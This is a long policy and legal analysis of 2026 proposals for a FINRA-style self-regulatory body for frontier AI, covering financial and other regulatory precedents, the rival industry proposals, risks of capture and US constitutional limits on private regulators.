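FINRA is a private non-profit company. Its power comes from a federal law that requires almost every firm trading securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one that serves general stockbrokers. A firm that FINRA expels therefore loses most of its business. According to Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, funded by industry fees.

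FINRA's board has twelve public governors and ten industry governors, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a member firm, while industry governors must have a current or recent tie to one. Small, mid-sized and large firms elect seven of the ten industry governors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, must approve the by-laws and so has a say in the board's make-up, though it doesn't appoint the board.

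New rules usually start with FINRA's staff, who consult committees of member firms. Once the board approves a draft, FINRA files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and must approve it if it is consistent with securities law. The SEC normally has 45 days from publication to approve the rule, reject it or open a fuller review, and the whole process can take 240 days. If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule counts as approved, much as a fishery plan does when the Secretary of Commerce doesn't respond. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules without waiting for a proposal, though Thomas says it rarely does.

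FINRA's examiners inspect member firms, which must hand over records and answer questions on request. If the examiners find a violation and the firm won't settle, a hearing panel decides the case. The panel normally consists of two people from the industry and a hearing officer who works for FINRA. It can impose a fine, a suspension or a permanent bar. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court.

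### How the SEC's supervision grew

Stock exchanges were already disciplining their members when Congress created the SEC in 1934, but thousands of dealers traded outside the exchanges and had no comparable body to discipline them. The Maloney Act of 1938 let these dealers form associations and register them with the SEC. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, said the government should keep a shotgun behind the door, loaded but, he hoped, never used.

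The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939. Membership was voluntary, but the Act allowed the association to forbid its members to give non-members the trade discounts they gave one another. A dealer who didn't join had to buy from members at the same prices as the public.

The SEC's early control was fairly loose. The SEC could block new NASD rules, but they took effect unless it did, and it could demand changes only on certain subjects. In the late 1960s many brokerage firms failed after trading outgrew their ability to process the paperwork, and the New York Stock Exchange was still fixing the commissions its members charged. Congress concluded that the industry needed closer supervision, and the 1975 amendments required SEC approval, after public comment, for nearly all rule changes. They also gave the SEC its general power to rewrite rules and let it punish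 a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) that failed to enforce them.

The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that Congress did not generally require brokers to join an SRO until 1983, and uses this to argue that an AI body should start out voluntary.

Even the stronger supervision missed a serious problem. In 1994 two economists found that dealers on Nasdaq, a market the NASD owned, almost never quoted many leading stocks in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to police the dealers, and the NASD agreed to give at least half of its board seats to people outside the industry. In 2007 the NASD merged with part of the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to form FINRA.

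### A supervisor that can set the agenda but not write the rule

Congress gave the government supervisor less authority over electricity reliability standards. A blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and two years later a statute made the standards compulsory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to propose one on a specified matter, but it can't write one itself.

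FERC used this power after gunmen fired on a substation near San Jose, California, in April 2013 and disabled 17 transformers. In March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard for protecting critical sites from physical attack. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November. So a supervisor without drafting powers can still get a rule on a new danger fairly quickly, at least if the industry cooperates. If NERC proposes a weak standard, FERC can only send it back.

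NERC also shows that industry can have influence without holding board seats. Its trustees are all independent except the chief executive, but utilities and other interested parties vote on each draft standard in a weighted ballot. A draft normally needs two-thirds support before it goes to the trustees.

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority is a private body that writes safety and anti-doping rules for thoroughbred racing under a 2020 statute. Its board has five independent directors and four from the industry. The Federal Trade Commission must approve its rules and has also been able to change them since 2022.

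Thomas wants an AI supervisor to have both FERC's power and the SEC's. It could request a rule on a specified topic by a statutory deadline, and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. He reasons that without this pressure, an SRO would write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop.

### The AI proposals of 2026

In his first article, published in April, Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, argued that developers cut back on safety because careful companies release later and lose customers. He argued that compulsory membership of an SRO would solve this by holding all developers to the same rules. Under his proposal, Congress would create a new agency, which would recognise the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing industry body, as the SRO. Each member would have a board seat. His July article replaced each firm's seat with elected industry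 governors and proposed building the supervisor out of CAISI, the government's existing evaluator.

Google's June 2026 white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, links to the April article and calls its own version a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. On 14 July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. According to the story, carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and it was unclear what tests the regulator would require or who would pay for it.

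The other two leading developers want a government agency to have the main role. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would give CAISI a permanent statutory basis. Anthropic's June framework (2026) combines independent evaluators with an agency that could act on their findings.

| Proposal | Board | Funding | Developers or models covered | Supervisor or agency | When testing becomes compulsory | Power to block a release |
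|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas (July version) | Independent majority of two or three; members elect the industry governors | A charge on computing providers | At first, developers with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations | An agency built from CAISI, within the Commerce Department | Once Congress passes a statute and the rules are in force | Yes; models must pass the SRO's tests |
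| Google | Independent directors and industry representatives, in no stated ratio | Industry | At first 10²⁶ operations, then a test of capabilities | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Possibly once the FARO has adopted technical standards | None clearly stated |
| Hassabis | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source members | Mostly industry | Models that reach benchmarks the body sets | Federal government; no agency named | Once the tests prove "effective and robust" | Yes, in the compulsory phase |
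| Bessent plan | Not public | Unclear | Top models; no public threshold | SEC, reportedly | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI | None; CAISI is a public agency | Congress | The most capable models; no threshold given | CAISI, under a Cabinet-level official | Once CAISI has the expertise and capacity | No |
| Anthropic | None; an agency decides | Government money or an industry pool could pay evaluators | More than 10²⁵ operations, plus a revenue or spending test | An agency it does not name | Outside evaluation within six months of enactment | Several options, including a court order |

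Hassabis proposed an independent majority in his interview in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), where he spoke of filling the board with winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Thomas would prefer people with judgement and experience of adversarial oversight, closer to activist investors than to eminent academics, since the staff would do the technical work. Under Thomas's design, new independent governors would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. He expects this to produce governors whom the industry respects, but it would also let the industry reject anyone it considers too strict.

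The proposals also differ on who decides which companies the rules cover. Hassabis would let the standards body set the benchmarks for this. Thomas would have the supervisor set them, because existing members of the body would want benchmarks that favor them. Thomas's approach is safer, although the supervisor would need technical advice from the body it is supposed to be independent of.

Google's plan is the mildest of those modelled on FINRA. Until technical standards exist, auditors would check once a year whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. The developer could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would go confidentially to the FARO. Walker (2026) describes the audits as voluntary in Google's announcement of the plan, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*. Google's list of precedents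 is also loose, since it includes the American Medical Association, which publishes a code of ethics but doesn't license doctors.

Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would eventually have to have their models evaluated by CAISI before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time. She also warns that Congress might cancel state laws before the federal system could replace them.

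Anthropic sets out several ways to stop a dangerous model. In one, an agency could act if an evaluation was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer's own assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer or bar it from releasing more models until it corrected the problem. To prevent abuse, the law could prohibit the agency from acting on its own view of the risk, or make it ask a court for each remedy. The provision on time and access is particularly useful because it would give a developer a reason not to rush its evaluators.

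### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

Anthropic's framework is the most developed legal text among the proposals. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft the company has shared with members of Congress. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticises these conditions as too narrow and notes that developers might pay the evaluators.

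Hassabis told Axios that he wanted his proposed body to be operating before the end of the year, but in early December it was still an idea. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, published on 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) list a FINRA-style organisation among the options under discussion but argue for a new expert agency. The administration does not appear to have published the Bessent plan. It went ahead with the voluntary White House Accord, and in October President Trump announced a unit under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026).

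Congress has not adopted any of these designs. Senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The Democratic senator Maria Cantwell then proposed another design, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards and independent auditors would check compliance before release. Tam, in *United States*, a law-firm survey from late November, describes several bipartisan proposals for audits, testing and emergency shutdowns, none of which had become law.

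### What could begin without Congress

An AI SRO needs a statute to have the powers that make FINRA effective. Only Congress can require developers to join, give the rules the force of law, grant a long-term antitrust exemption for members' cooperation and give an agency supervisory power. Making the SEC the supervisor would still require legislation, because its authority over SROs covers only the securities business.

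A voluntary body could still be useful. Thomas suggests the president sponsor one under the Defense Production Act, which would give its members some antitrust protection. The body could write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI, and the government could refuse to buy from developers that ignored approved guidelines. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. The six signatories of the Accord could also agree to use such a body's tests in the external audits they have promised, so that all six faced the same questions.

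The history of the NASD offers only limited support for this approach. Membership in the NASD was also voluntary, but a statute defined its duties, the SEC supervised it, and dealers who stayed out paid more for their stock. An AI body's main inducement would be federal contracts, and a developer with enough private customers could probably manage without them. NASD membership also took more than four decades to become compulsory for most brokers.

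Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who heads the safety non-profit LawZero, accepts the practical case for a voluntary start but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system. Hassabis would first require the tests to prove effective, but he sets no date and doesn't say who would decide. The Washington Examiner article, by a principal at the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy, proposes that any compulsory system expire after five years unless Congress renews it.

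### Industry capture and new competitors

Critics mainly worry that the industry would control its own regulator. Kahn collects several complaints about FINRA. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA can label firms with a bad record as restricted, but SLCG, a consultancy, found that FINRA restricted none in the first year, although at least 13 appeared to qualify. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has an interest in finding fault with FINRA, but others can check the public records it used.

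The danger would be greater in AI, because an AI SRO might have a dozen members where FINRA has thousands. A few companies can coordinate more easily, and the SRO could hardly expel one of the largest without shutting down a big part of the market. Thomas replies that the public and the supervisor could also watch a dozen companies far more closely, and that the independent majority would outvote the industry. He adds that each developer would want the SRO to be strict with its rivals. That is plausible for rules that burden one company more than another, but the members have a common interest in leniency on rules that would delay everyone's products. An AI SRO would most need the independent governors and the supervisor when it deals with rules of this second kind.

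Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, doubt that board seats are enough, because public governors can develop conflicts of interest over time. They would have money from outside the industry pay for defining what "safe" means, developers pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions carry out the evaluations. This would remove the industry from the most sensitive decisions, but it would also give up much of what makes an SRO attractive to developers. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, draws on financial regulation to argue that SROs can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

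Existing members might also write rules that keep new competitors out. Thomas thinks this is less of a problem than in stockbroking, because a company that can spend billions of dollars on computing can afford to comply. Newcomers and their investors could also object during the public comment period. His reply addresses the cost of compliance but not rules that favor one kind of product. For example, if the SRO required developers to be able to withdraw an unsafe model, a company that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) couldn't comply, because it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

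Hassabis would give the open-source community seats on the board. In Thomas's July design, companies that deploy open-weight models would have no part in the SRO and would follow rules the supervisor writes. Foreign developers would have no votes. Thomas considers it unthinkable that Congress would let a Chinese company help write American safety rules or test the hacking abilities of a model like Mythos.

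### An inexpert or political supervisor

The SEC knows how to supervise an SRO but can't judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Thomas finds every other candidate flawed as well, and settles on CAISI because it already tests models. But Kahn reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice for the post because he once worked for Anthropic. A supervisor that won't hire people who have worked at a leading developer will struggle to find experts.

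Without such experts, the supervisor would have to take the SRO's word on technical questions, and its power to approve rules would be mostly formal. Secrecy makes supervision harder. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies, and its most important findings might be classified. The supervisor's experts would therefore also need security clearances.

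Political control is a problem for any supervisor. Thomas notes that after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. He relies on the SRO's board for independence. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The statute would also limit the subjects on which the supervisor could edit the SRO's rules, require the supervisor to give reasons, and let courts settle disputes.

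These protections would make it harder for a president to punish or favour particular developers than it was in June 2026, when an export-control directive was enough to restrict Anthropic's models. But the supervisor would still approve the SRO's budget and could veto new governors, so an administration could put considerable pressure on the board over time. The board's independence also raises constitutional questions.

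Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages of industry funding, high salaries and faster rule-making, but argues that it never does. This is a little too strong, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, runs on fees from those banks and sets its own pay scale. But it doesn't pay anything like the $1 million a year that Thomas gives as a benchmark for a good AI engineer, and it has to follow normal rule-making procedures. The case for an SRO therefore depends heavily on whether it needs to pay staff that much.

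### The failed safeguards before an AI SRO

Suppose Congress had adopted Thomas's design before the developer in the hypothetical case prepared its release. His April article gives an example about biological risk that can easily be adapted to hacking. A model that scored above a threshold on a hacking benchmark would need further safety tests, and its developer could not release it if the results were inadequate. The model in the hypothetical case would almost certainly score above the threshold.

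If one of the SRO's own examiners got past both safeguards a week before the release, the developer would have to wait. It could still argue that no ordinary attacker could use the examiner's methods. A good rule would specify in advance how much skill and time the examiner may use, so that the two sides wouldn't have to negotiate it. Thomas wants disputes to lead to repairs where possible, so the developer would probably install its better filter a month later and the examiners would test the model again. A formal hearing, followed by appeals to the SRO's board, the supervisor and a federal court, would probably take longer.

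The argument about the rival would lose most of its force, because the rival's model would have to pass the same tests. It would keep some force if the rival were a foreign company that published its model's weights. Thomas would forbid American businesses to deploy a model that hadn't passed, but he accepts that determined users would get it anyway.

If the case reached the SRO's board, nearly every industry governor would come from a competitor that might gain from the delay, because the SRO would have only about a dozen members. Hydrolevel's rival gained in a similar way from a committee's opinion on boiler safety. The board would do better to leave such appeals to its independent governors, though Thomas doesn't propose this.

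An outside evaluator under contract with the developer would have no formal way to bring its findings to the SRO. It would have to persuade the developer's safety officer, who would belong to a committee that reports directly to the board. The SRO could require officers to hold a licence before they sign off on safety tests, and an officer who ignored the evaluator's findings would risk losing it.

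All of this assumes the SRO had already written a rule on safeguards against hacking. If it hadn't, the supervisor could order it to propose one, but not within a week. Under the April article's proposal, small updates to testing methods would take effect at once, but the developer would surely object that a change that blocks its release isn't small. Without a rule, the developer would have violated nothing and could release the model on schedule.

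## Constitutional limits in the United States on private power

Even with a rule in place, a developer could ask a court to let it release a model, arguing that Congress may not give a self-regulatory organization (SRO) the power to block the release. The argument would rest mainly on the private nondelegation doctrine, under which a private party may exercise governmental power only if it is subordinate to public officials who supervise it.

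The doctrine follows from the way the Constitution divides power among Congress, the president and the courts. In *Oklahoma v. United States* (2025), a ruling on horse racing by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton reasoned that because the branches can't transfer their powers to one another, they also can't transfer unchecked power to a private organisation that nobody elected or can impeach.

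### From coal mines to telephone charges

In 1935 Congress passed a law to stabilise the coal industry. If producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half of miners, the agreement bound every mine in the scheme. Every mine owed a 15 per cent tax on its sales, but those in the scheme got most of it back. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), partly because large producers could set the hours of their smaller competitors and no official had to approve the result.

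Congress tried again in 1937 with a law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's supervision and the commission set the prices. An industry may therefore draft the rules that govern it if government officials make the final decision.

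A 2008 law required Amtrak, the national passenger railway company, and the Federal Railroad Administration to write punctuality standards together, and an arbitrator could settle any disagreement. Amtrak runs mostly on track that freight railways own, and a freight railway that delayed Amtrak's trains could face an investigation and have to pay damages. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down, holding that a company with as much say as an agency isn't subordinate to that agency.

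In 2015, the Supreme Court set aside the D.C. Circuit's 2013 ruling without rejecting its reasoning. It held that Amtrak is part of the government, whatever Congress calls it, largely because the president appoints most of its board. After further rulings, the D.C. Circuit struck the arbitrator from the law in 2018 and upheld the rest, since the Federal Railroad Administration could then refuse any standard it disliked. Under the 2013 reasoning, a legally private council in which public and private members vote together could not hold regulatory power merely because officials had half the votes.

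In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld an arrangement in which a private non-profit helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) run a fund for affordable phone and internet services. The non-profit projects the fund's finances, and the FCC uses the projections to set what phone companies pay each quarter. The Fifth Circuit's *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026) lists the Supreme Court's reasons. The FCC appoints the non-profit's board and approves its budget. The non-profit makes no policy and must follow the FCC's directions, and the FCC can review its work from scratch. Its projections have no legal effect until the FCC accepts them.

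A court applying these cases to an AI body would probably ask the following questions.

1. Can the supervising agency reject or change the body's rules because it disagrees with them, or only because they break the law?
2. Do the body's decisions affect anyone before the agency has reviewed them?
3. Does the body make policy, or does it apply rules that officials have set?
4. Can the agency control the body in other ways, such as by choosing its board or approving its budget?

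The Supreme Court hasn't said how to weigh an agency's final say over a private body's rules against its lack of control over that body's board and budget. The Fifth Circuit considers the final say over rules more important.

### Racehorses and private enforcement

Appeals courts have disagreed most sharply over the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the private body that writes the rules for thoroughbred racing. At first, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule that was consistent with the 2020 statute. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC said it had no power to question the policy. The Fifth Circuit held in November 2022 that this arrangement put a private body above a government agency.

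Within weeks, Congress amended the law to let the FTC repeal, add to or change the Authority's rules, copying the SEC's power over FINRA. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended law accept the Authority's role in writing rules, so an AI SRO could probably draft rules on the same terms.

The courts disagree about the Authority's enforcement powers. It can investigate people, issue subpoenas, search stables, impose fines and sue for injunctions. Anyone it punishes can appeal to an administrative law judge and then to the FTC, but the penalty normally applies during the appeal. In one case, a vet received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban after private investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. He had bought it long before it was banned and forgotten it was there. The FTC declined to review the decision.

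By the end of 2024 the Sixth and Eighth Circuits had upheld these enforcement powers and the Fifth had struck them down. On 30 June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three judgments and told the courts to reconsider the cases in light of *Consumers' Research*. The Sixth Circuit upheld the law again that December, reasoning that the FTC has the final say because it can review every penalty afresh and restrict the Authority's investigations by rule.

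The Fifth Circuit struck down the Authority's enforcement powers again on 11 June 2026. Judge Kyle Duncan wrote that investigating, searching and suing are themselves uses of executive power, and that the Authority can do all three without the FTC's permission. If someone settles to avoid a larger fine, the FTC may never review the case. He also rejected the idea that the FTC could require the Authority to ask first, because the statute gives the Authority these powers and an agency can't rewrite a statute.

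The Fifth Circuit's position fits *Consumers' Research* better, because the FCC's non-profit could not affect anyone until the FCC acted. The Sixth Circuit fairly replies that people who attack a whole statute must show that it has no lawful application, and that the FTC might supervise investigations closely enough by rule. Anyone drafting an AI statute should still plan for the Fifth Circuit's stricter view, because a developer based in Texas could sue there unless Congress sends all challenges to another court.

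The states that lost in the Sixth Circuit asked the Supreme Court for review in May 2026. The Court's docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026) shows that the government and the Authority had until 28 August to respond. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), a law firm's July review of the litigation, reports that the Fifth Circuit had put its ruling on hold and that the Eighth Circuit had yet to decide its case again. The law therefore remained in force in most of the country.

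### Expulsion before the SEC has reviewed it

In 2022 FINRA punished the brokerage Alpine Securities and ordered it to stop breaking certain rules. FINRA later concluded that Alpine had disobeyed the order and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. Alpine went to court over the proceeding, under which expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review the merits.

In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the deadline to request review had passed. WSHB's *Challenging FINRA's Authority* explains that expulsion effectively shuts a firm out of the securities industry, so a later victory before the SEC could come too late. The court let the fast-track proceeding continue, though one of the three judges would have stopped that too.

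This ruling was preliminary. The court found that Alpine would probably win on this point and left the larger questions about FINRA open. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). In April 2026 a trial judge, Beryl Howell, dismissed the lawsuit. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that she ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight counts and found that she had no jurisdiction over the remaining one, a claim that firms facing penalties are entitled to a jury.

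Thomas's plan would shield an AI SRO from political pressure by denying the supervisor the power to remove board members and limiting its power to edit rules. The horseracing and Alpine rulings expose a weakness in this design. The Fifth Circuit thought FINRA's position safer than the Horseracing Authority's because the SEC can remove FINRA's directors for cause, enforce the rules itself and take away FINRA's role. The limit on editing also resembles the original horseracing law, under which the FTC couldn't overrule a policy it disliked. The supervisor could still step in when the SRO's response is inadequate, which helps, but the design would be safer if the supervisor could change any rule that binds developers.

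### Who has to appoint the members

Under the Appointments Clause, the president must appoint federal officers with the Senate's consent, but Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint lower-ranking officers. The Supreme Court treats people as officers if they hold a continuing position and exercise "significant authority" under federal law. The clause therefore doesn't allow industry or civil society to fill a seat by itself if the person who holds it is an officer.

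*Lofstad v. Raimondo* (2024) applied this rule to one of the US fishery councils. Two New Jersey fishermen challenged a decision of the Mid-Atlantic council that moved part of the permitted catch of summer flounder, scup and black sea bass from commercial to recreational fishing. The Third Circuit held that the council's members were officers because the Secretary of Commerce could not take certain steps, such as repealing a fishery plan, without their consent. Members could block these steps by doing nothing, and nobody above them could overrule the block. Because the members had not been properly appointed, the court removed the blocking powers from the statute and let the council go on proposing plans.

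Veto power can make someone an officer even if that person can't issue orders. If Congress created an AI council and barred the government from relaxing a safety standard without the council's agreement, its members would have to be properly appointed as officers.

A private body can fall outside the Appointments Clause. To decide whether the Horseracing Authority was private, the Fifth Circuit used the test from *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), a case about Amtrak. Under that test, a corporation is part of the government if Congress created it by a special law to pursue governmental objectives and the government keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The Authority's founders incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the statute, and it chooses its own directors, so the court considered it private.

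Under present case law, the same test prevents stakeholders from choosing the members of a federal multi-stakeholder AI body that makes final decisions. Congress could recognise an existing private organisation, such as the developers' Frontier Model Forum, and let developers, scientists and civil society choose its members, but the organisation would have to remain subordinate to an agency. Alternatively, Congress could create a public council that makes final decisions, but the president or a department head would have to appoint its members. Interest groups could still suggest candidates, as state governors do for the fishery councils.

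Alpine tried to exploit this division. Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together* summarises Alpine's argument that FINRA violates the Constitution either as a private body with too much governmental power or as a public one whose officers were not properly appointed. Judge Howell held that FINRA is private and rejected the appointments claim.

Some critics think courts should stop asking whether a body is private. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the clause should apply to anyone who holds significant federal power, because otherwise Congress could escape constitutional limits by giving that power to a corporation. The Fifth Circuit answers that the private nondelegation doctrine already prevents this by requiring the corporation to remain subordinate to an agency.

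Morgan (2026) goes further in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, arguing that FINRA enforces federal law even though its examiners and rule-writers weren't appointed as the Appointments Clause requires, and that a similar body for AI would be unlawful too. He is a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group that has argued in another case that FINRA is unconstitutional. His argument is coherent, but it depends on the Supreme Court changing its approach. He doesn't discuss *Lebron*, and the 2026 rulings on FINRA and the Horseracing Authority both went against his position. Congress might still want a fallback provision that would transfer the SRO's powers to its supervisor if he turned out to be right.

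### Where independence can lie after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For most of the last century, Congress could make a commission independent by allowing the president to remove its members only for serious failings. President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, without citing any of the grounds listed in the statute. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for him six to three. According to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026), the Court held that Congress can't stop the president from removing the heads of agencies that exercise executive power at will. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protection.

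The ruling has limits. McGraw Hill's *Trump v. Slaughter Supreme Court Ruling Explained* (2026) notes that Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that some offices have no executive power, citing the Tax Court and the Federal Reserve's board. On the same day, the Court declined to let the president remove Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court Allows Trump to Fire FTC Member but Not Fed Director* describes that decision as narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let her argue her case. An AI agency that fined developers or stopped releases would resemble the FTC much more than the Tax Court.

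Congress therefore can't make an AI regulator independent by protecting the official in charge from being fired. Giving the job to a private board helps only partly, because the private nondelegation doctrine requires a government agency to supervise the board, and the president can fire that agency's head. If the board refused to pass a model from a developer the president favoured, the president could tell the agency to overrule it.

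Congress can still protect the findings. A statute could let evaluators publish their results without the supervisor's permission, require the supervisor to explain in writing why it rejected a finding, and let affected people challenge the decision in court. The president would still control the decision, but the supervisor would have to justify it in light of the public record. Judges, whom the president can't remove, could overturn it if the reasons were poor.

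### Competitors as judges

The Constitution also requires due process, which includes a decision-maker without a personal stake in the case. The D.C. Circuit applied this rule in the Amtrak litigation in 2016, holding that Congress can't let a profit-seeking company regulate its competitors, even if the company is legally part of the government.

The owners and trainers who challenged the Horseracing Authority made a similar claim and lost. The statute bars officers of industry groups and people with financial interests in the horses it covers from the Authority's board. The Fifth Circuit held that the challengers hadn't offered enough evidence of bias, since they had little beyond the members' biographies.

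Two older Supreme Court cases about optometrists suggest that courts are more tolerant of competitors who write general rules than of competitors who judge a particular rival. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), a board of independent optometrists in Alabama tried to revoke the licences of optometrists who worked for a chain. The Court agreed that the board was biased because its members stood to gain the chain's customers. In *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979), the Court allowed independent optometrists to hold most seats on a Texas board that regulated the whole profession, but noted that anyone facing discipline was entitled to a fair hearing.

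The industry governors of an AI SRO could therefore probably vote on a general rule about safeguards, but a court might well overturn an order against one developer if that developer's rivals had voted on it.

The Appointments Clause and the federal nondelegation doctrine don't apply to state bodies, so California and Illinois have more freedom than the federal government to experiment with private evaluators. Both states are still bound by due process, as the federal government is, and by their own constitutions.

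### An AI body's functions, from safest to riskiest

Publishing a test is the safest function, because anyone may do it without governmental power. A law becomes a problem if it requires developers to pass whatever test a private body publishes, including future versions that no official has seen. An agency can solve this by adopting each version. Thomas's idea of letting small updates take effect immediately would probably survive a constitutional challenge if the agency could suspend them, since the Fifth Circuit refused to strike down the horseracing law over a possible gap between when a rule takes effect and when the FTC reviews it.

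Compulsory auditing also carries little constitutional risk if the auditor only reports. Public companies already have to hire private accountants, and Illinois will require large AI developers to hire auditors. Under the federal FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would also decide whether a developer's precautions leave an acceptable level of catastrophic risk. As long as that judgement only informs a government official, it resembles the recommendations the Supreme Court accepted in 2025. If developers had to carry out whatever the verifier recommended, a private firm would in effect decide how much danger the public must accept. A court would probably reject that unless the developer could first ask the official to overrule the verifier.

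Appeals courts are divided on compelled access. An evaluator working under contract has only the rights the developer gave it, but a private body that can demand records under threat of a fine has something close to subpoena power. In the Fifth Circuit, a government official would have to approve the demand beforehand. The FRONTIER Act would let verifiers demand records directly, backed by a daily fine. Congress could reduce the constitutional risk by letting the developer raise objections with the government before any fine starts to accrue.

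An AI regulator that tried to impose large fines through its own hearings could also expect a legal challenge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants are entitled to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud. Lawyers still disagree about how far that ruling extends.

Revoking a voluntary certificate raises no constitutional problem, because the developer can carry on without it. If a developer needs the certificate to sell its model, revocation resembles the expulsion in *Alpine*, and the agency would need to review it before it took effect. The comparison is inexact because a brokerage that loses its membership has to close, while an AI developer that loses one certificate can usually keep selling its older models.

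Blocking a release is the riskiest function for a private body. Congress might try to avoid the problem by banning all releases itself and letting the SRO approve exceptions. The Supreme Court rejected a similar arrangement in *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust v. Roberge* (1928). A city had allowed a home for elderly poor people to open only if the owners of two-thirds of the nearby property consented. The Court objected that the owners could refuse for selfish or arbitrary reasons and that nobody could review their refusal. An AI statute with clear criteria and a quick appeal to an agency would be much easier to defend.

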